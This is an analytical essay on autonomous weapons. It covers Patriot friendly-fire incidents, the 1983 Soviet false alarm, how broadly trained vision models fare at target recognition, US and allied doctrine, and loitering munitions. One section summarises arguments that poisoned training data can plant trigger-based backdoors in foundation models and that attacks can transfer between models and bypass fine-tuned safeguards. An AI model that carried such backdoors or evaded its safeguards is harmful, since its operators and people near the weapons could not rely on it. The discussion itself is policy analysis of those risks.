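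The battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no answer, most likely because the aircraft's IFF equipment had lost power without warning the airmen. The battery could not try the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it.

The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had focused on reacting quickly and trusting the system rather than on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They fired, and both airmen died. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

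US Central Command blamed the aircraft's IFF equipment and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and one of them is good evidence for narrow limits. The inquiry found that the criteria "should have been much tauter", meaning that they should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. A narrower target profile might well have excluded the Tornado. But the battery also needed more information, including the missing codes and the wider air picture.

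On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed the pilot. Accounts of the cause differ. According to a press report on Central Command's findings, reposted by the AI Incident Database, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile, and the agreement made all three crews more confident.

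Scharre, by contrast, describes a false missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their systems on standby. When the false track appeared, an operator switched the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. Investigators never established why the interceptor hit the F/A-18, though the interceptor's seeker may have picked up the jet after launch.

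If the press report is right, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because a shared fault could have caused the same error in both.

Such accidents were likely because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged missiles nine times, a ratio that the Defense Science Board put at 4,000 to 1. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those two made up 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements. If Patriots had fired on 1% of friendly flights, they would have made about 410 such attacks.

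The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, with many real targets and no time to deliberate. It was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened.

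### The false alarm of 1983

The Soviet satellites behind the false alarm of 26 September 1983 had an even narrower task, spotting the hot exhaust of American missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct how the satellites probably failed. The designers knew that sunlight reflecting off the Earth could look like exhaust, so they chose orbits from which the satellites viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, across the edge of the planet. At that angle, a thick layer of air was meant to absorb most of the reflected light.

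Shortly after midnight in Moscow, one satellite, the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun lined up, which could happen only near the equinox. High clouds over Montana, above most of the air that would have absorbed the light, probably reflected concentrated sunlight into the sensor. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported one launch, then four more. The designers had chosen the satellite's viewing angle to prevent false alarms, but it contributed to this one.

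Petrov, the officer who had to validate the warning, had been taught that a US attack would be massive, and reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar was weak evidence at first, because it could detect missiles only about 15 minutes after the satellites could. His doubt also fits the base rates, since nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very reliable detector will produce mostly false alarms.

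But wider context could have led to the opposite decision. Relations with the West were tense, and Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion. An officer who gave this more weight might have believed the alarm. Petrov's assumption would also have misled him if the United States had chosen a limited strike.

The Soviet Union responded with narrow fixes rather than a more general system. It apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. It also changed the software to filter out such events, according to another press report reposted by the AI Incident Database. (The same report says an American early-warning radar mistook the rising moon for a missile in 1960.) A second narrow sensor that fails under different conditions can make up for some of the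 first one's brittleness.

### Whether broader models make fewer mistakes

In both the Tornado case and the 1983 alarm, the machine lacked information that would have exposed the mistake. This suggests that a model trained on a wider range of data would do better. The best-known early evidence comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a very large collection of images paired with text. CLIP compares a picture with a list of possible labels, so it can sort pictures into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognise.

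*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compared CLIP with models built for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, on seven other collections with naturally different pictures. Existing models did much worse on these than on ImageNet, but CLIP reduced the gap by up to 75%. As a hypothetical example, if an ordinary model fell from 80% accuracy to 40%, a model with a 75% smaller gap would fall from 80% to 70%.

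Later work traced the improvement to the data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP-style models with ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. The CLIP-style models were no more robust, even though they had learned from captions as well. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that further training on ImageNet (fine-tuning) made CLIP less robust to changes in the pictures, although it kept part of its advantage. Specialising a broad model can therefore remove some of the robustness that came from its breadth. The advantage also has limits, since CLIP models were not significantly more robust when researchers started from a different collection of photographs instead of ImageNet.

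Results from 2025 and 2026 are also mixed. *REOBench* (2025) tested models on degraded satellite and aerial images. Models trained on both images and language usually lost less than 10% of their performance, while those trained only on images tended to lose more. The difference was smaller for object detection, which is closer to what a weapon does. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that general vision-language models cope fairly well with many common kinds of image damage, but less well with noise, blur and snow. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that larger models are not always more robust, and that different model families have different weaknesses.

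Military images are a harder test. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) used a detector to find vehicles and asked general-purpose models to name them. The images showed eight types of military vehicle at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres. With a list of labels and instructions to reason in steps, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right about 74% of the time at 1 kilometre and 73% at 2 kilometres. Its accuracy fell to 36% between 3 and 5 kilometres.

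On ordinary and greyscale images, the general models were much better than the detector at naming unfamiliar vehicles, and they could remove some of its false detections. They also made strange mistakes. In simulated bad weather, the best model labelled a tank as a boat, and its explanation cited a curved hull and surrounding water. The broader reasoning only made the error more persuasive. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the study's percentages are out of date. The study also didn't include a recogniser trained specifically on these vehicles, which would have been the fairest test of a narrow system.

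Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detectors on military footage that none of them could have seen in training. The footage consisted of 3,316 frames from France and Norway, showing tanks, other vehicles and people, sometimes behind trees or in snow. Bigger models generally did better, and two of the three strongest families had trained on more varied data than the rest. But even the best model had an average precision of 29%, on a scale from 0 to 100% where higher scores mean finding more objects with fewer false alarms.

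The team then fine-tuned the detectors on civilian drone footage. For the model with the best overall score, average precision changed as follows:

| | Seen from the air | Seen from the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.7% | 29.7% |
| After fine-tuning on drone footage | 25.8% | 21.9% |

Specialisation improved detection from the intended view and worsened it from the other. This is brittleness on a small scale, although all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so location may explain part of the difference. Some errors were harmless, such as outlining a tank without its gun barrel. But the test put tanks, cars and vans into one "vehicle" class, so the detectors never had to tell a tank from a car. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images remains crucial.

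Tsourveloudis shows why a broad model may still need a narrow task. The test used 3,592 aerial images containing objects from 80 categories, and the best of five general detectors found a quarter of the objects. Another detector scored 0.5% when it searched for all 80 categories at once, on a measure that combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. Its score rose to between 6% and 7% when it searched only for the categories present, about three per image. That is still very poor, and a weapon would not have that list in advance, but the improvement suggests that many errors come from having too many possible answers.

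None of these three studies compared a purpose-built military recogniser with a current general-purpose model on the same unfamiliar images, so they don't show which would make fewer mistakes in war. They do suggest that a recogniser benefits from broad training and from a short list of things to look for. An army could combine the two by training software on millions of varied images, adding military ones, and still letting the weapon attack only three types of vehicle. Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest something similar because large models are too slow for many real-time uses but could be used to train smaller, specialised ones. A rule that limits target types would permit this design, but a rule against broadly trained software would forbid it and might increase the number of wrong attacks.

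### The case for keeping commercial models out

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial foundation models, their term for general-purpose models, bring vulnerabilities that could outweigh any benefit. They are concerned with the whole process of finding targets, including language models that write intelligence reports, but much of their argument also applies to a target recogniser inside a weapon.

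Companies collect training data for commercial models from across the web, where an attacker could plant examples that teach a model a hidden behaviour. This behaviour would appear only in response to a trigger, such as a particular pattern on a vehicle. People who label the data or rate a model's answers could do similar damage, on purpose or by accident. Armed forces normally require traceability, meaning a record of where every part of a system came from, but Khlaaf and colleagues point out that commercial models have no such record.

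Another problem is that an enemy can use the same commercial model, or a closely related one, to practise attacks. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research showing that attacks that work on one foundation model can transfer to others, and they argue that attackers could bypass any safeguards a military adds through fine-tuning. Observers can also recover some of a model's training data from its answers alone. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models altogether.

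Khlaaf and colleagues also state that narrowly tailored military models are more effective at their task. Their support for this is thin, because one of their two sources is a magazine article about small language models, and the paper does not compare error rates for target recognition. They don't present narrow systems as safe either. They say Israel's Gospel and Lavender targeting systems, which are not foundation models, made error-prone predictions that contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza. They expect that a foundation model built by a military itself would still be inaccurate and leak data.

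The security argument is stronger than the accuracy argument. Deliberate attacks don't show up in average test scores, so a model could do better in snow and fog and still contain a flaw that an enemy had planted. However, a ban on commercial general-purpose models would remove only part of the danger. Nearly all the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested, including small ones, were first trained on the same public collection of civilian photographs. A narrow weapon built this way also relies on data that nobody has fully traced. Security depends on where the data and the model came from, and limiting the number of tasks doesn't control that.

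### Human error

It is hard to say whether either kind of software is better than people, because none of the three studies of aerial and military images measured how well people did on the same pictures. Combat records don't show this either, because the Patriot's 18% is the error rate of crews and computers together, and nobody knows how often the same crews would have fired without the computer's label.

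People also make such mistakes without machine error. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon during a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised fire, which wounded two Rangers. The reports agreed but were all wrong, as with the two Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board reports that an American aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, mistaking it for an enemy air-defence system.

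Ramos thinks software could have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports, but he opposes letting it decide. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitude, but considers them unsuitable for close combat, where fighters hide among civilians and a person at a window may be holding a rifle or hanging laundry. The distinction is sensible for recognizing targets. But the Patriot hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet, in the kind of uncluttered sky that Ramos considers easier for machines.

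## Human control after launch, and what military doctrine requires

Any weapon that recognises its own targets will sometimes pick the wrong one. The resulting harm depends partly on how many more wrong attacks it makes before somebody stops it. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the damage a system could do from when it starts to fail until an operator corrects it.

The danger an autonomous weapon poses depends partly on its task. A drone armed with a taser is less hazardous than one that drops 2,000-pound bombs, and either is more hazardous over a city than over open sea. The rest of the danger depends mostly on how long it takes someone to intervene, because a weapon that attacks quickly, carries many munitions and flies far can do a great deal of damage in minutes.

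### Counting wrong attacks

Suppose a reusable drone attacks every 20 seconds and has started to mistake ordinary trucks for rocket launchers. Its supervisor needs 60 seconds to notice, decide what to do and send a command. The drone makes about three wrong attacks in that time:

*wrong attacks ≈ time to correction / time between attacks*

The number of munitions on board limits how many wrong attacks a drone can make. If it carries eight missiles and nobody can reach it, it can make up to eight.

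A single-use munition can make only one wrong attack, which is an advantage of a simple design. But if a crew launches 50 identical munitions together and they share a fault, they could make 50 wrong attacks. Scharre therefore advises militaries to add up the potential damage from all weapons of the same type in operation at once.

Launching munitions one at a time helps only if the results come back quickly. Suppose a crew launches one every two minutes, and each flies for half an hour before it strikes. By the time the crew learns that the first one hit the wrong thing, about 15 more are in the air. The crew can stop launching, but it can't stop those 15 unless it can recall them.

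Scharre compares two existing weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so crews have to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. Even if both used the same seeker and software, a fault that made them attack the wrong radars would be more dangerous in the Harpy, because it has more time and a larger area in which to find one. Scharre adds that crews may be unable to recall Harpies already in flight.

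He also imagines two radar-hunting drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One needs human approval for each target. Its damage potential is close to the HARM's, even though it searches as widely as a Harpy. The other attacks without approval and could keep hitting the wrong targets until it runs out of missiles. All four weapons have the same narrow task and the same target type, so the large differences in risk come from search time, human approval and the number of shots.

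A disposable weapon has another advantage in a crisis. A Harpy can't come back, so nobody would send one on patrol, and launching it is already a decision to use force. A commander could send a reusable drone to patrol a tense border before any fighting. If that drone is allowed to attack on its own, Scharre argues, the commander may have delegated the decision to start hostilities. The drone might correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it when nobody wanted a war. Some newer loitering munitions can land and fly again, which weakens this advantage.

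A malfunctioning weapon can hinder friendly forces even if it never fires, because they would have to stay out of the area around it. Scharre credits the researcher John Borrie with comparing such a weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys its owner.

### Limits and what defeats them

Designers and commanders can restrict a weapon in several ways, each with its own weakness.

| Limit | How it works | What can defeat it |
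|---|---|---|
| Area | The weapon attacks only inside set coordinates | False satellite-navigation signals; neutral ships or aircraft that enter the area |
| Duration | A timer ends the search | A ceasefire or other change before the timer runs out |
| Target type | The weapon attacks only what matches its profile | Decoys, unfamiliar conditions, neutral forces with the same equipment |
| Number of attacks | The software or the magazine sets a maximum | Large salvos |
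| Abort command | An operator calls off the attack by radio | Jamming, delay, an inattentive operator |
| Self-destruct | The weapon destroys itself if it finds no target | A faulty mechanism, or debris that falls on people |

Shortening the search is probably the easiest of these, because it doesn't require better recognition software. Suppose a munition flies over an area with no real targets, examines one new object every minute, and wrongly flags 1% of them as targets. Cutting the search from 150 minutes to 15 reduces the chance that it attacks something from 78% to 14%.

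A time limit may expire before the munition finds a real target. If the enemy hides its launchers and brings them out for a few minutes at a time, commanders will want munitions that can wait for hours, so they will have a reason to loosen the limit that helps most.

Self-destruct mechanisms are less reassuring when armies use weapons in bulk. If 10,000 munitions find no target and 1% of their mechanisms fail, 100 armed warheads remain on the ground, and some may be in a neighbouring country.

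### Radio links and jamming

An abort command needs a working radio link. Enemies can jam the link, and transmissions can reveal where the weapon or its operator is. The equipment also adds weight and cost.

Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact. One option is to let it attack only while it receives a permission signal. If permission expires after 30 seconds, the drone that attacks every 20 seconds can make only one or two attacks after the signal stops. But an enemy who blocks the signal for 30 seconds disarms every such weapon in range. An army that expects heavy jamming has a strong reason to let its weapons keep attacking without a signal, and once they can, it may see little point in paying for the link.

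How much control the operator loses depends on when the weapon loses contact. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target after losing the connection, according to Just Security. The operator had already chosen that target, so losing contact removed only the chance to change the decision. The Russian V2U can reportedly do everything from searching for a target to striking it without a link.

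A narrow weapon may therefore be the hardest to recall. A large drone that does many jobs can justify several radios, and it needs them anyway to send back pictures. Scharre notes that sending an image for a human to approve takes relatively little bandwidth, and that a controller in a nearby aircraft could use a short-range link. A small munition with one job has less room and a smaller budget. Its makers can also argue for leaving the radio out, since a weapon that attacks only radars seems to need less watching. If it has no link, correction takes as long as its remaining flight time.

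Armies can keep a link between a weapon and its operator after launch. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect, though the cable limits their range. An army could also require a link on every munition above a certain flight time. But a rule that limits only a weapon's tasks or targets doesn't preserve the link, and could make it easier for an army to drop it.

### Whether supervisors intervene in time

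Even with a good communications link, supervisors have to doubt the machine at the right moment. Automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's output, makes them less likely to do so.

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, while students without one responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

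The exact rates for soldiers in an air-defence battery would differ from those for students in a laboratory. But the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had also learned in training to trust its system. If a supervisor caught 59% of wrong attacks, the other 41% would still go ahead.

Knowledge of AI seems to help people use its advice well, up to a point. In a 2024 experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 adults from nine countries identified aircraft, some of them with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, though this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Short training courses could therefore increase overreliance if they teach operators about a system but not its failures.

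Taking over suddenly from automation is also difficult. Scharre gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The airspeed sensors froze, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots identified the problem within 11 seconds. At that point the aircraft was flying normally at a safe height, but the pilots misunderstood what it was doing, made a series of errors and stalled it. All 228 people on board died. Scharre blames the crash partly on opaque automation and thinks a simpler aircraft would probably not have confused the pilots in the same way.

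Simple weapons have an advantage here because supervisors can understand them more quickly. But a narrow weapon that works perfectly in its usual conditions gives its supervisor less practice at noticing mistakes. Someone who has watched 200 correct attacks has little reason to question the next one, even if it is the first in snow.

In most cases, then, a supervisor does more to limit damage than to prevent it. Scharre makes the same point about weapons whose operators approve every attack, since the operators may not realise something is wrong until the first strike has hit. Limiting the damage may not be enough to prevent escalation. Stopping a drone after one wrong attack prevents the next seven, but the first might already have sunk a neutral ship.

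### What the US directive requires

Armed forces already restrict autonomous weapons in practice. The ICRC has said they typically use these weapons to defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming missiles and similar objects, usually for short periods, in places with few civilians, and with an operator who can switch the weapon off. Armed forces can abandon these practices at any time, so it matters what the written rules require.

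The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains some of the most detailed public rules. Its basic standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre led the working group that drafted the original 2012 version, according to the introduction to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), which may be why so much of the directive concerns unintended engagements.

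The directive doesn't say what level is appropriate. According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the term is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The term doesn't require a person to approve each target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the 2012 policy, and the 2023 revision didn't add it. Horowitz, who by then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

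The rule on time and area is more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and a geographic area that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A munition without a radio can't receive input, so it has to stop. But the directive sets no maximum for either the period or the area, so 20 minutes over a stretch of sea and two days over a province could both comply in principle, if the commander intended it and the reviewers accepted it.

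The directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, but again sets no maximum failure rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest level possible. Officials could therefore accept one wrong attack in 100 for one weapon and allow only one in 10,000 for another.

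The directive favours software that can be updated. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. After later changes, they must test it again to confirm that critical safety features still work. The delay before Dhahran shows why quick reprogramming is sensible, and retesting addresses the weaker test record of each new version. But the directive does not prohibit a weapon that learns in use.

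It also adopts the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. This principle is the closest it comes to requiring narrow capability, but the principle limits a system's approved uses rather than its capabilities. A general-purpose model could satisfy it if the Pentagon defined and tested each use.

### Senior review and who escapes it

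Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Each time, the officials include two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

The exemptions depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. Applied to some examples, they work out as follows.

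| Weapon | Does a person select the target? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at one known radar | Yes | No |
| Supervised defence of a crewed base against a missile attack | No | No |
| Supervised defence of an uncrewed ship against other vessels | No | No |
| Non-lethal jammer that chooses which radars to disrupt | No | No |
| Munition that hunts for one model of radar | No | Yes |
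| Munition that hunts for any armoured vehicle | No | Yes |

Some forms of narrowness help a weapon qualify for an exemption. In the two defensive cases, the weapon must serve a limited purpose and attack only equipment ("materiel"), and an operator must be able to intervene. But a short list of targets is not enough by itself, which is why the last two rows have the same answer. The directive states that a particular model of tank is not a "specific target group", so a munition that will attack only that model still selects its own targets.

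The defensive exemptions may be too broad to limit escalation risk. A supervised Patriot battery defending a base would qualify, since an aircraft counts as equipment even with people inside, and Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The 2023 revision added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Unlike the exemption for crewed platforms, it does not mention urgent or mass attacks. An uncrewed ship in disputed waters could therefore fire on an approaching crewed boat with a weapon that never required senior review. The operator might stop the weapon in time, but otherwise it could kill people to protect a ship with no one aboard.

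Exempt weapons are still subject to testing, legal review and the ordinary procurement rules. The directive doesn't cover mines at all, although they are among the simplest self-triggering weapons.

The review gives designers some reason to keep a weapon within its original limits. An approved weapon needs new approval if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. A munition approved for use against ships at sea would need another review before the Pentagon adapted it to hunt vehicles in towns. This requirement comes closer than anything else in the directive to limiting the growth of capability, but it only makes that growth slower and more visible.

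It is unclear how often the review has happened. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or some had received waivers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, a power that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises as a loophole. This power matters most in a crisis, when commanders are most likely to call a need urgent. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on such waivers among the notable AI measures in the defence authorisation act for 2026.

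In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon projects with AI capabilities don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects the watchdog surveyed included target recognition and a system for seeing through camouflage.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

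On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House argued that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with unnecessary bureaucracy while competitors kept building autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It presented annual reviews as a way to keep up with rapidly changing capabilities.

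The order retains some language on safety, requiring AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But the order tends to favour breadth, calling for making the most advanced models widely available and for sharing technology across several missions where possible. It also defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Supporters of narrow limits would rather prevent a weapon from operating outside those conditions.

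A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in host countries (Gallego, 2026). After such an incident, a government might stop US forces from using its bases or airspace. Gallego argued that this gives adversaries a reason to cause an incident deliberately, by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon has fielded in a hurry. This is the best objection concerning escalation, because a more reliable recogniser doesn't remove the incentive, and an enemy may find it easier to stage an incident if it can predict how a weapon will respond.

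EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected on civil-liberties grounds, saying the order paid only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems and keep a human in the loop for lethal ones. But the directive has never required a human in the loop for lethal weapons.

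The Pentagon has said less about its own reasons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. The Pentagon's other plans suggest why it wants speed. On 30 November 2026, officials set out a timetable for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the command's mission as building uncrewed weapons rapidly and at scale while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Building weapons at that scale would raise the number of engagements, so the rate of unintended ones would have to fall to keep the total number of unintended engagements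 constant.

The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without publishing it. The presidential order also called for a classified annex, so some changes may never become public.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the existing review into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop an attack, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

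Under a strict reading, simple weapons would have the most trouble meeting those requirements. A timer might count as a way to stop an attack, but once a munition with no radio is launched, nobody can supervise it or control it manually. A more sophisticated drone with a good communications link could comply more easily. The bill's testing rules would also depend on the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

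### Whether any doctrine limits capability

Britain's Ministry of Defence similarly calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean supervising the weapon live or setting its operating limits in advance, so the policy doesn't automatically rule out a Harpy-like munition. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, turns the ministry's ethical principles into procedures. Teams must assess risks throughout a system's life, and named senior officers answer for how their organisations use AI. The rulebook governs how people justify and manage a system but doesn't limit what the system can do.

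NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 that resemble the Pentagon's. They call for well-defined uses, testing within those uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's members buy most of the alliance's weapons and approve them under their own rules, so the principles serve mainly as a shared minimum.

Less is publicly known about China and Russia. Neither has published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon and what tests it must pass. Russia has told UN delegates that states can exercise control by limiting a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of use, but it wants each state to choose its own methods. China has called for human control, and its proposed criteria for unacceptable weapons include the ability to expand their own capabilities by learning. This criterion would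 limit capability, but it is a diplomatic position, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese military applies it when buying weapons.

The American, British and NATO texts therefore regulate reliability and responsibility much more than capability. They cover whether a weapon works as intended, whether it has been tested, and who answers for it. This focus is reasonable because a rule against broadly trained software could increase the number of mistaken attacks. But what counts as "reliable enough" changes with the technology and with the pressure to field it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also appealed to reliability when he refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, saying that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough. That objection would no longer apply once the models improved sufficiently. As of that dispute in early 2026,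 the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

One rule in the Senate draft would not expire. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however well the software performed in tests. The committee did not include a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

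## What loitering munitions have done in combat

Armed forces have used loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria, Ukraine and South Asia, which provides some combat evidence for testing the arguments about narrow weapons. But that evidence is poor because a loitering munition usually destroys itself, the side that launched it seldom publishes its records, and the side it hit may have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

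### From radar seekers to onboard recognition

The Harpy is the oldest and narrowest of the well-known types. IAI (2025), the Israeli company that makes it, advertises it as "fully autonomous". The Harpy carries no camera, so nobody can look at the target before it strikes.

The Harpy's successor, the Harop, can home in on radars and also has daylight and infrared cameras. An operator watches the video, picks a target and can call off the attack. The Harop can therefore hit far more kinds of target, including ones that emit no signal, and people have more control over each strike. It weighs 135 kilograms, flies up to 200 kilometres and stays in the air for up to nine hours.

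IAI's newer Mini Harpy combines the two seekers in a 50-kilogram weapon. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and attack against fixed and moving targets "of all types". On its website, IAI offers a choice of operator control or full autonomy, so the wreckage of a Mini Harpy would not show whether an operator had chosen its target.

The newest types carry a small computer that recognises objects in camera images. The table compares five of these weapons.

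| Weapon | What it can recognise | Can operators call it off? | Evidence of autonomous attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar signals in its library | Perhaps not, but it aborts if the radar goes silent | Built for them; use in combat unconfirmed |
| Harop | Radar signals; operators identify other targets on video | Yes | Possibly capable of them; sold as operator-controlled |
| Mini Harpy | Radar signals and objects on camera | Yes | Sold with autonomy as an option |
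| Kargu-2 | People, animals and vehicles, according to its maker | Only with a working link | Disputed |
| Russian Molniya with an added computer | Object types it has trained on, such as propane tanks | No, because it has no antenna | Substantial but incomplete evidence from 2026 |

### What Bode and Watts found

The most detailed public survey is Bode and Watts's *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), which catalogues 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries and studies their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. It relies on brochures, official statements, press reports and social media.

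All 24 appeared to have some automatic navigation, and makers advertised most of them as needing a person to approve each strike. A majority had a way to abort an attack, and the maker of the Israeli SkyStriker says its operators can do so up to two seconds before impact. But at least eight appeared to have software that recognises targets or objects, and Bode and Watts concluded that many could probably find and attack targets without further human help if their users allowed it.

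The first loitering munitions were built to attack radars, but that is the main purpose of only three of the 24. About half are mainly for attacking people and unarmoured vehicles, and 14 can carry fragmentation warheads. Makers advertise several for use in cities.

Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions have already weakened human control over particular strikes, making it "more nominal than meaningful" in some cases. They recommend keeping direct human assessment of each target, limiting the time and area of operation, banning machine learning from targeting functions, and banning target profiles that represent people. Most of these limits would narrow what the weapons can do, but the first requires human control and would rule out the Harpy, the narrowest weapon in the catalogue.

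The study is better evidence of what companies sell than of what soldiers do. Bode and Watts warn that makers exaggerate autonomy to buyers and play it down to diplomats, and that an advertised capability may never have been switched on. They couldn't establish whether anyone had used the Harpy in autonomous mode. They chose weapons partly for their prominence, so the proportions don't describe the whole market. The study has no error rates, so it can't show whether the broader weapons hit the wrong target more often.

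In its 2020 war with Armenia, Azerbaijan had about 50 Harop, 80 Orbiter 1K and 100 SkyStriker loitering munitions. Many videos show their strikes, but not whether software or an operator picked each target. In 2016, an Armenian official reported that a Harop had hit a bus and killed seven military volunteers. Nobody outside Azerbaijan's armed forces can tell whether an operator chose the bus using the Harop's video feed or software chose it.

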